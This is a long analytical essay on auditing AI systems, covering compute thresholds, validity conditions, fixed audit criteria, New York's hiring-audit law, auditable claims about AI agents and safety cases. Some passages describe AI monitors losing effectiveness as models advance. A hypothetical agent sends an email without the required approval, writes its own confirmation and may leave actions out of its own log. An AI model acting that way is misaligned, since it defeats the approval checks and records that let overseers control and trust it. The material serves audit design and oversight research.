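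In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). A regulator who examined only models above that threshold would have missed them. Developers had learned to get more capability from the same amount of computing, which made a fixed compute threshold a less reliable guide to capability.

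Anthropic had changed its own advice by then. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the advice harder to dismiss as self-serving.

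Changes in how developers train models may make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* reports that the computing used in a later training stage, which teaches a model to reason, had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while computing for the first stage had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the later stage yields more capability per operation, the combined total becomes a less and less reliable measure of what the model can do.

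A fixed threshold can also capture too many models, because as developers use more computing power, ordinary models eventually exceed a level that only the most advanced once reached. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. That threshold might therefore cover many unremarkable models and still miss some dangerous ones.

Other single measures have similar trouble. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. Kaplan replied by comparing loss with a broader capability score, and IT之家 gave the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

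| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement, but o3, a more capable model, would not have. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 gives the same result. The figures show the danger of relying on loss alone, but they don't rule out OpenAI's proposal, which was to combine loss with other measurements.

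Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply, which is that a crude filter can still save a lot of work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and advised regulators to update them and add other measures. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the obvious alternative, testing every new model for dangerous abilities, would burden startups with slow, expensive evaluations.

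The example supports only the narrow conclusion that an outdated threshold does the most harm when people treat it as enough to settle a claim. If an auditor had to accept "trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations" as proof that a model was not at the frontier, several Claude models would have counted as non-frontier in 2026. An auditor who could choose the evidence would have tested what the models could do.

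One could instead keep fixed criteria and revise them more often. The NCSC does this with its list of claims, which it reviews between October and December each year and republishes the following February. Annual revision may be enough for cameras and routers, but Anthropic's recommended threshold fell by a factor of ten in less than a year. A standards body would have needed time to notice the change, consult and agree on a new number, and until then auditors could only have applied the old one.

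### When evidence loses its force

A developer may use an AI model to monitor an AI agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and blocks anything harmful. A safety case could cite such a monitor as evidence that the agent is unlikely to cause serious damage unnoticed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

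A case can weaken even if the developer leaves the monitor unchanged, because the same software may catch less when it watches a newer model. The developer would still comply with a rule that only required a monitor, but in a claim-based audit, somebody has to argue that the monitor is good enough for the current model.

Tests of capability also become less informative as models improve. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they would take a human programmer. This method worked well for GPT-4, which could handle tasks of about four minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR could not estimate its limit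 precisely. If a developer claimed that the model could not manage tasks longer than 20 hours, METR's result would neither support nor refute the claim.

An auditor free to choose could look for other evidence, such as results on harder tasks or records of how the developer's own staff use the model. But good evidence may not exist. Pachocki expects current methods for auditing alignment, meaning whether a model shares its developers' aims, to get worse. If all the available tests become weak, an auditor may be tempted to treat many weak results as a strong case. The auditor should instead leave the claim unproven. This is easier under Principles Based Assurance than under a pass-or-fail scheme, because the report can record a claim as unproven.

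### Validity conditions and expiry

Even well-chosen evidence describes a system at a particular time. A *validity condition* is a stated fact on which an audit's conclusion depends, such as the model's version. Unlike an assumption, it is something the auditor can check when writing the report, but it may later stop being true. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include these conditions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. A lapsed finding may still be correct, but the auditor's report no longer gives readers a reason to believe it.

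It helps to attach conditions to each piece of evidence and not only to the report as a whole. If a piece of evidence E depends on conditions V₁ to Vₙ, then it supports its subclaim at a given time only if all of them hold at that time:

E counts at time t only if V₁(t) and V₂(t) and … and Vₙ(t)

A change then removes only the evidence that depended on what changed. If the auditor attached one list to the whole report, even a small change would cancel the whole report, and readers would soon ignore the cancellations.

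Someone still has to decide which changes matter. A developer has a reason to call a change minor, because a major one means paying for more work. So even an audit that leaves the choice of evidence open needs a few fixed rules, and the safest course is to agree beforehand on a list of changes that will always cause a finding to lapse.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching reviews to how quickly conditions change. Slow-changing conditions, such as governance and safety culture, would get periodic, thorough assessments. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automatic monitoring would cover conditions that change from day to day, including a system's configuration and how it responds to other software.

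A simple calculation shows why a calendar alone is not enough. Suppose a supplier changes its model at random times, on average once every eight weeks. The chance that no change happens within t weeks is:

e^(−t/8)

The chance that a finding about the model still holds after 13 weeks is about 20 per cent, so a company that reviewed its assistant every quarter would usually reach the next review with findings about a model it no longer used. If the company changes its policy on staff access to customer data about once every three years, or 156 weeks, the chance that a finding about the policy still holds after 13 weeks is e^(−13/156), or about 92 per cent. Quarterly reviews are frequent enough for the policy, but the auditor needs to hear about each change to the model when it happens.

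A review schedule can go out of date. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An auditor who chose six-monthly reviews in 2025 would have found about twice as much development to examine between visits. Tying reviews to releases or measured changes in capability would be better than tying them to a number of months.

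Frequent updates cost money, and Spencer was unsure who should pay. If the NCSC required manufacturers to keep their reports up to date, some might avoid the scheme because they could not predict the cost. But if updates were optional, customers might lose confidence in the reports. He suggested that contracts set the price and response time for small updates, such as assessing how a newly discovered vulnerability affects the argument. He also wanted customers to be told when a newer report appears, since they might otherwise keep relying on an old one.

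### What a new model does to the shop's case

On 12 October the supplier of the shop's AI model replaces it with a new one. The shop trains the new model on the same support chats and releases it as version 4.3, with the same database, tools and monitoring software.

The original claim covered July to September, so events in October can't make it false. But a customer who opens the chat window in November wants to know about version 4.3. The shop therefore has to make a new claim for October to December, with the same limit of fewer than one leak in 100,000 sessions. The auditor then checks which of the old evidence can support the new claim.

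| Evidence | Still usable for version 4.3? | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the database's access rules | Yes, if the rules and tools are the same | Show that nobody has changed them |
| Penetration test | Partly | Repeat the attacks that depended on persuading the model |
| Count of sessions that opened misfiled records | No | Count again, and correct the misfiled records |
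| Records of how staff cleaned the old chats | Yes | Confirm that the new model used the same cleaned chats |
| Search of replies for personal details missed in cleaning | No | Search the new model's replies |
| Supplier's statement that it never had the shop's chats | No | Obtain a statement about the new model |
| Log of how fast staff repaired faults | Yes, if the same team and alarms remain | Check the staffing and alarm settings |
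| Replays that measured leaks during a fault | No | Run the replays on the new model |

The inspection survives because the database refuses requests for other customers' records whatever model sends them. The count of misfiled records is more fragile than it looks. The new model did not cause the filing errors, but it may look up more records to answer the same question. If it opened twice as many, the limit of 12 sessions with a leak from this source might rise to 24. With the old figures for the other branches, the total would be:

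24 + 6 + 10 = 40

That is about 1.3 per 100,000 across 3 million sessions, which is over the limit. The shop could lower the figure by correcting the records, which would also help with every later model.

A change of model is no reason to think that staff now repair faults more slowly, but a more talkative model might leak more often while a fault lasts. If new replays leaked in one session in 1,000, twice the earlier rate, the limit for this branch would double from 10 to 20.

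The shop could not replace all this with a live trial of the new model, because the trial would take too long. Suppose the shop gives version 4.3 to 5 per cent of its customers and spots every leak. Even if it saw none, it would need about 300,000 sessions to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The assistant handles roughly 33,000 sessions a day, so the trial would get about 1,600 of them and last around six months. If the supplier changes the model every eight weeks, it would replace version 4.3 before the trial finished.

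This is a strong practical reason to let auditors choose the evidence. If a rule required direct proof from live sessions, the model would usually be replaced before the proof was ready. The database inspection takes much less time, and its findings still hold after most updates. Developers who expect frequent changes therefore have good reason to enforce important limits outside the model, where auditors can check them this way.

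Until the new work is complete, the shop should state that the auditor's findings on database access still apply and that those on the model's recall of old chats lapsed on 12 October. A program could publish the notice that findings have lapsed automatically, by comparing the model identifier in each session's record with the one in the audit report. This would work only if the supplier changed the identifier whenever it changed the model.

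### Lax standards and lenient auditors

Critics worry that letting auditors choose the evidence makes audits too lenient. A developer can propose convenient claims, offer whatever evidence it has, and look for an auditor who will accept them. With a fixed checklist, an outsider can at least see which items are incomplete.

This is partly true. Rushby supports assurance cases, but his largest concern is that a custom-made case may receive little independent review. Many specialists examine a public standard before an industry adopts it, whereas a single case may have no readers beyond its developer and the regulator. Reviewers also tend to look for reasons to agree with the case in front of them. Spencer expected some laboratories to become known as more cautious than others, and a developer looking for an easy audit could use those reputations to avoid the cautious ones.

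Fixed criteria have not prevented such behaviour, however. Spencer's interviewees told stories of manufacturers gaming evaluations, even though certification schemes had existed for several decades. When a standard specifies the test, manufacturers can prepare for it. Leaving the choice of evidence open makes cheating harder if the auditor chooses what to examine and doesn't say in advance, but easier if the developer chooses. The NCSC's scheme allows manufacturers to assess themselves, and a buyer should give much less weight to a report in which the same company picked the claims, the evidence and the assessor.

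Rushby's remedy is to start most cases from a shared template that many experts have examined, and then customise it. The NCSC's claims trees serve roughly as such templates. A manufacturer that departs from the standard claims has to show that its own claims serve the principle equally well. Readers can compare the two lists and notice the departures, which they couldn't do if manufacturers chose their claims with no standard list.

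To stop manufacturers from trying one laboratory after another, Spencer recommended that each new evaluation refer to all earlier ones of the same product, and that a central register make this possible. The register would work only if it recorded evaluations when they began. Otherwise a manufacturer that expected a bad result could cancel the contract before the laboratory finished its report and start again elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms for the same purpose, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

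Auditors may also have an interest in being too harsh. A laboratory could mark claims as unproven to sell the manufacturer more tests, and Spencer advised the NCSC to watch for this. A register would show different patterns for lenient and greedy auditors, because a lenient auditor would rarely report an unproven claim, while a greedy one would report many that disappeared after a second payment.

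These safeguards deal with dishonest or careless audits better than with the lack of a minimum standard. The NCSC's scheme passes unproven claims to the buyer as risks to manage, which is reasonable when the buyer would suffer the harm. A hospital that buys a camera with a poor log can weigh the danger to its own building. An AI model that helps a stranger write malicious software harms people who never bought it or saw the report, and who had no chance to refuse the risk. For claims about such harm, disclosure to the customer is not enough, and someone other than the developer and its customers has to decide how much evidence is sufficient before the model is released.

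## The case for fixing the criteria before the audit

*Criteria* are the standards against which an auditor judges a claim, including how much evidence is enough. People who favour fixed criteria want the developer and the auditor to settle them before anyone examines the evidence. Readers could then compare audits, neither side could change the criteria after seeing the results, and a second auditor could check the first one's work.

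AudResults are hard to compare when each auditor chooses its own measure, even if every auditor is honest. ICAEW, a British body for accountants, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. A railway with no competitors could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

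The online shop's case shows how criteria can change once the results are known. Its claim allowed at most 29 sessions with a leak. Suppose the auditor finds 33, and in five of them the assistant revealed only a first name. The shop might then argue that a first name alone is not personal data, which would bring the total down to 28, within the limit. This may be a sensible definition, but readers could not tell whether the shop chose it for that reason or because it produced a pass. Fixing the definition in June would have prevented this doubt. Fixing the limit also protects the shop from an auditor who finds 20 leaks and then decides that only ten are acceptable.

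Vague standards also protect careless auditors, because it is hard to show that an auditor was wrong to find the evidence "convincing". If the criteria specify which records count and what they must show, another person can check the same records and either reach the same answer or find the mistake.

### What accountants settle before accepting the work

Accountants already work this way when they check things other than past financial figures, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for this work, requires an auditor to check before accepting a job that the criteria are suitable and that the people who will rely on the report can see them. The auditor must also expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. If the client's restrictions would make a conclusion impossible, the auditor must refuse the job unless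 the law requires the auditor to accept it.

Suitable criteria have five characteristics. The last column gives criteria for the shop's assistant that would lack them.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Unsuitable criterion for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make a decision | The assistant replies within two seconds |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could reasonably change their decision | A count of leaks in chats that ignores emails |
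| Reliability | Different auditors would get reasonably consistent results | "Leaks are rare" |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | A count that omits the weeks with known faults |
| Understandability | Readers can follow the result | A limit written in the shop's internal error codes |

Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they meet the readers' needs and come from either the law or an expert body with a transparent process. They can't presume this of criteria written for a single audit, which are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its readers. The IAASB also considers who selected the criteria, and has more confidence in the purpose of an audit when its intended readers helped choose them.

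Criteria fixed before an audit can still change. The auditor may agree to new terms with reasonable justification, but may not disregard evidence obtained under the old ones. The standard distinguishes *reasonable assurance* from *limited assurance*, which involves less work and a greater risk of a wrong conclusion. A client cannot move down to limited assurance just because the evidence for reasonable assurance is missing. If the criteria prove unsuitable during the audit, the auditor must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays has to qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one.

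A law can serve as the criteria only if it is specific enough. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply with it. If so, the company has to write down how it applied the law, and the auditor judges against both the law and that document. New York City's law on hiring software did not clearly meet this standard.

### New York City's law on hiring software

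Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

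0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposed the *criterion audit* for laws of this kind. An independent auditor turns the law into a public list of conditions, all of which a system must meet. The company submits documents for each condition, and the auditor verifies them, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes the result for every condition and certifies whether the system passed.

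Lam and colleagues wrote 14 conditions for the New York law. Eight concerned the statistics. The other six, which the law did not require, covered whether someone in the company was accountable for bias and whether the company had assessed the risks. They added these six because a ratio depends on earlier choices. For example, if the software lists candidates over several pages, those on the first page may be far more likely to get an interview. An auditor who learns of this from the risk assessment can ask whether the ratio takes it into account.

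Lam and colleagues all worked for a company that sold these audits, so they had a commercial interest in the method, but they were frank about its problems. Little stopped auditors from winning clients by making their audits easy to pass, and employers could shop around for a favourable opinion. A tool's owner could also comply with the law even if the tool failed its audit.

The same year, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, described an audit as a hypothesis test, the statistical method for deciding whether data are strong enough to reject a starting assumption. Let g(f) measure how far a system f falls short of a requirement, so that the system complies if g(f) is zero or less. For the four-fifths rule, g(f) would be 0.8 minus the impact ratio. An auditor who presumes compliance starts from this assumption:

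g(f) ≤ 0

An auditor who presumes compliance abandons that presumption only if the data would be unlikely for a compliant system. If the auditor instead presumes non-compliance, g(f) > 0, the employer has to supply the evidence to overturn it.

Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men but only 35 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.7. Even if the tool's true ratio were 0.8, chance would produce a shortfall this large in about one sample in five. An auditor who presumes compliance and accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accusing an employer would have to pass the tool, while an auditor who presumes non-compliance would fail it on the same data. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, chance would produce a shortfall this large less than 1 per cent of the time, and both auditors would fail the tool. A presumption of compliance therefore gives an employer a reason to release little data.

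The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which presumption applies. The choice matters because a test can reject its starting assumption but cannot confirm it. Under a presumption of compliance, an employer with a perfectly fair tool might therefore never obtain a significant result. Cen and Alur propose that the auditor settle the presumption, the tolerable rate of error and the assumptions about the data at the start. Their method suits requirements that can be expressed as a number. It does not show why a system made a particular mistake or how to correct it.

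### What happened when others checked the audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The missing reports did not prove that anyone had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry more weight than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no audit online might have no such tool, might have judged its tool exempt, or might have withheld a bad result.

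Employers could save money by not publishing their results, because the fine could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case might cost much more. This may be one reason almost all the published ratios were above 0.8, since employers with worse results had more to lose by publishing.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which the rules prohibit auditors from inferring. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule. For example, suppose that 40 more people applied to the first tool, which had a ratio of exactly 0.8, without stating their sex, and that it advanced four of them. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 44 of 140 women, and the true ratio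 was about 0.63.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 employers' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office. It also relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the recommended changes.

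This is a poor record for a law that specified the measure in advance. It is weaker evidence against fixed criteria in general, because the law left much else open, including which tools it covered and which data to use. The Comptroller's review also supports the argument about accountability. State officials could show that the city had probably missed 16 problems because both checked against the same published requirements. If each of the 32 auditors had been free to define a bias audit, the Comptroller would have had a much harder time showing that the city had made mistakes.

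### What makes a claim auditable

In October 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applied the accountants' preconditions to AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails. Zhao would fix more than New York did, including the records that count as evidence and who writes them. The main example is an agent that summarises a folder of documents for a firm and emails files to people outside. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim about one month:

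| What the claim must name | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: before an email with an attachment leaves the firm, a signed-in person must have approved a *grant*, a permission that names its recipient and file |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log (the agent); the log of grants (an authorisation server); the delivery log (the mail gateway, which all external email must pass) |
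| Decision rule | The conditions for each of three verdicts |

The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that any of these emails violated the policy. When the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must also be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every such email and that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. The students in New York could not decide either way for most employers.

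Zhao made up the firm's records as a teaching example and ran no agent. The case therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence of how often agents send emails without approval or how well auditors would apply the rule.

In State A, the first of five states of evidence, the auditor has only the agent's settings. These include an approval step but let the agent write to any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The permission is too broad, but the auditor cannot tell from the settings what the agent sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.

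In State B, the three logs agree about one email. The server recorded that a user approved a grant at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway recorded the delivery a second after that. The recipient and the file's *hash*, a checksum calculated from its contents, match in all three logs. This email met the policy, but the March claim needs the same match for every other email.

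State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation that the user supposedly gave in the chat window, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period but contains no grant for this email. That contradicts the March claim, however many other emails complied with the policy. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but the policy required a grant from the server, and the agent's own software wrote the confirmation.

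In State D, the agent's log records no grant for an email, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. The grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong. The auditor marks the email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In State E, the agent's log looks trustworthy because it is signed, each entry contains a hash of the one before, and all the checks succeed. But it lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict for the fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

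### Why an agent's own log is never enough

Zhao argues mathematically for requiring records that the agent does not write, assuming that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. Zhao also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team cannot alter their records. A decision rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

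Suppose the auditor reads only the agent's log, which lists two emails with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two in March, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log would be the same either way. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

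The first of Zhao's three conditions, *coverage*, follows from this. To support a claim about all the agent's actions, the auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. If, whatever else happened in March, a violation could have been added without changing the independent records, no sound rule can ever return "supported". One solution is a gateway that all email must pass through, because the third email would appear there.

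The second condition is *authorisation*. If only the agent's team records approvals, the records for March could be identical whether a person approved every email or nobody did and the agent's software wrote the confirmations itself. An independent record has the same problem if it omits a detail that the policy requires. If an approval doesn't name the recipient, for example, the person may have approved sending the file to somebody else. Zhao therefore requires an independent record of an approval that covers the details of each action. One approval may cover a batch of documents, and this may even be safer, since people who have to confirm every action separately may stop paying attention.

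The third condition is that an auditor must check completeness separately from integrity. Signatures and linked hashes can show that someone changed an entry, but not that an action is missing from the log. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The linked hashes revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

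Proving a violation takes much less evidence than proving compliance. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of permissions contains none for it, the claim is false regardless of what else happened in March.

These results depend on assumptions that favour the firm. If the agent could also invent entries, supporting a claim would be no easier, but the contradiction in State C would be weaker, because only the agent's own log connects that email to the agent. The writers are independent of the agent's team but not of the firm, which runs both the gateway and the authorisation server. A reader who distrusts the firm would therefore want a record from outside it, such as the recipients' mail logs. The three conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. A gateway provides full coverage only if no email can bypass it.

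### When a claim meets its criteria and harm goes unnoticed

Zhao acknowledges that the audited claim about March is narrower than the firm's public statement. The claim leaves out emails without attachments, so it could still be supported if the agent pasted a confidential contract into the body of an email. It also doesn't cover April. A reader who sees "supported" beside "a person approves every external email" would think the audit had established more than it did.

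The IAASB's standard partly remedies this problem. When an audit covers only part of a subject, the auditor should consider whether that part meets readers' needs and whether the company has left out a more important part that had a worse result. An auditor who followed this rule might refuse to audit a claim about attachments if most of the agent's emails had none. But the rule requires the auditor to use judgement, which fixed criteria were meant to reduce.

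Even criteria that a legislature chose can miss serious harm. In 2023 the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law settled its first case about a hiring algorithm, which had automatically rejected all older applicants. New York requires audits to report figures for race, ethnicity and sex, but not for age. The same tool could therefore have had an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group in a New York audit.

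A numerical threshold can be just as misleading. Zhao also used 1,187 agent configurations to test rules that flag AI agents with more access than their tasks require. The rules were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601, so a buyer who had set the pass mark at 0.6 would have had to accept a tool that made no distinctions. Zhao recommends comparing each result with such a trivial rule, separately for each source of data. The buyer could have written that comparison into the criteria if they had thought of it in time.

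Some claims cannot be handled this way at all. Zhao's method can determine whether a person approved an email, but not whether the person understood it. Record formats also cannot settle whether a rule about meaning was followed, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. The shop's definition of a leak is such a rule, because it includes hints that could let a customer work out a fact about someone else. A person therefore has to read the replies and judge whether they contain a leak.

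### Fixed criteria inside a flexible case

Supporters of fixed criteria can reply that they need not fix the whole case in advance. Zhao's method is meant for single claims, one level below the frameworks that organise an entire audit. ICAEW similarly advises that a company should convert ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security standard, into specific objectives for its own controls before an auditor checks those controls.

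One narrow subclaim in the shop's case was that staff repaired each fault within 10,000 sessions. Before the audit, the shop and the auditor could agree when a fault begins, which sessions count, who writes the incident log and what happens if part of it is missing. They could do the same for the inspection of the database. The argument that connects these subclaims to the top-level claim would stay open to challenge, and the auditor could still ask for evidence nobody had planned for. Under Principles Based Assurance, evaluators could likewise fix the test for each claim and still argue about whether the claims achieve the principle. Separating the tests from the argument would also limit the damage when criteria go out of date, since the auditor could replace one test without rewriting the case.

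This settles much of the dispute, but not over the steps higher up. The shop could meet every fixed criterion and still leak data by a route not on its list, such as a real complaint that a developer pasted into the assistant's instructions. No record can show that the list is complete. A strict supporter of fixed criteria would have the auditor report on the subclaims and give no verdict on the assistant as a whole. That report would be easy to check, but customers want the overall verdict, so the open approach has the stronger case at this level.

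The two sides also disagree about missing records. In State D, where the log is lost, an auditor with a free choice of evidence might interview the user, read the recipient's reply and conclude that a person had probably approved the email. Under Zhao's rule the email stays undecidable, because the policy requires a grant and neither source shows that one existed. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records do not show what happened. A firm that bears it has a reason to keep its logs safe, but a firm that expects a bad verdict may be better off losing the log if the uncertainty falls on the people whose documents it handles.

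## The case for trying to prove the claim false

Whether auditors choose their evidence freely or apply fixed criteria, they ask whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. Another approach is to assume the claim is false and look for proof. Auditors using either of the first two methods could miss the complaint pasted into the shop assistant's instructions. An auditor looking for any way the assistant could leak data would have more reason to read those instructions.

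### Why people who argue for safety can miss danger

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who works on the safety of engineered systems, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. That goal is a problem because, as Leveson contends in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, one can always argue that something is safe, and people who set out to prove it concentrate on the evidence in favour.

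Evidence for a claim can be one-sided without anyone being dishonest. Engineers who have to show that a brake works will test it in the conditions they designed it for. Each success makes them more confident, although they have learned nothing about the conditions they did not think of. The reviewer then reads a file full of successes. If the engineers had been asked to make the brake fail, they would have spent the same money testing it on ice, with worn parts and with careless drivers.

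In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Peter Ladkin describes confirmation bias as a cycle in which someone believes a thing, acts as if it were true, experiences the world that way and ends up believing it more firmly. Ladkin suspected that much less of this applies to system safety than critics suggest. But Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult to keep the bias out of a safety case.

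The critics' main example is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance plane, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. It caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to about 400 degrees. The manufacturer had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before. According to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

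Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, returned to the subject in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the manufacturer had left 40 per cent of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to the hot pipe. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod every day had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

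Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military safety cases generally. People wrote them to argue that a system was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases". He also warned that a GSN diagram can have the same fault, because its top goal is the conclusion its writer hopes to reach.

The Nimrod safety case shows how badly an assumption of safety can distort the argument. It is weaker evidence that a different goal would have saved the aircraft, because Haddon-Cave lists seven causes, including a design flaw from the 1960s, decades of fuel leaks that nobody found alarming, and funding cuts. He also considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly.

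In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias but thinks the remedy is a capable regulator who challenges the case. He thinks detailed rules have the same weakness, because they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also objects that Leveson relied heavily on Nimrod, which he regards as a seriously flawed version of the method. He could find no data to support Leveson's claim that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

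Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) likewise dismiss some objections to safety cases but find the risk of confirmation bias credible. The two sides therefore agree on the danger but differ over whether an outside challenge is enough to deal with it. An outsider who arrives late is less likely to change anything. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that bias is more likely when engineers write the case after finishing the system, because they are then under pressure to show that it is safe. An AI developer that starts its safety case shortly before releasing a model is in that position.

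### Defeaters

Engineers who accepted Leveson's point about bias have tried to build the search for danger into the case by including defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Old emails show 40 sessions in which the assistant gave a customer somebody else's address |
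| Undercutting | The argument that connects the subclaims to the claim | The list of ways that data could leak omits the assistant's standing instructions |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The penetration testers attacked version 4.1, but customers were using version 4.2 |

Only the emails would prove the shop's claim false, because 40 is over the limit of 29. The other two defeaters leave the claim without enough support, but it might still be true. An auditor who reported all three as "problems" would hide this difference from readers.

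A defeater has to be specific enough for someone to answer. "AI is unpredictable" gives the shop nothing to investigate, but the shop can check the gap in the list by reading the standing instructions and searching past replies for anything copied from them. The doubt may be about the auditor as well as the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the possibility that personal bias has affected the case.

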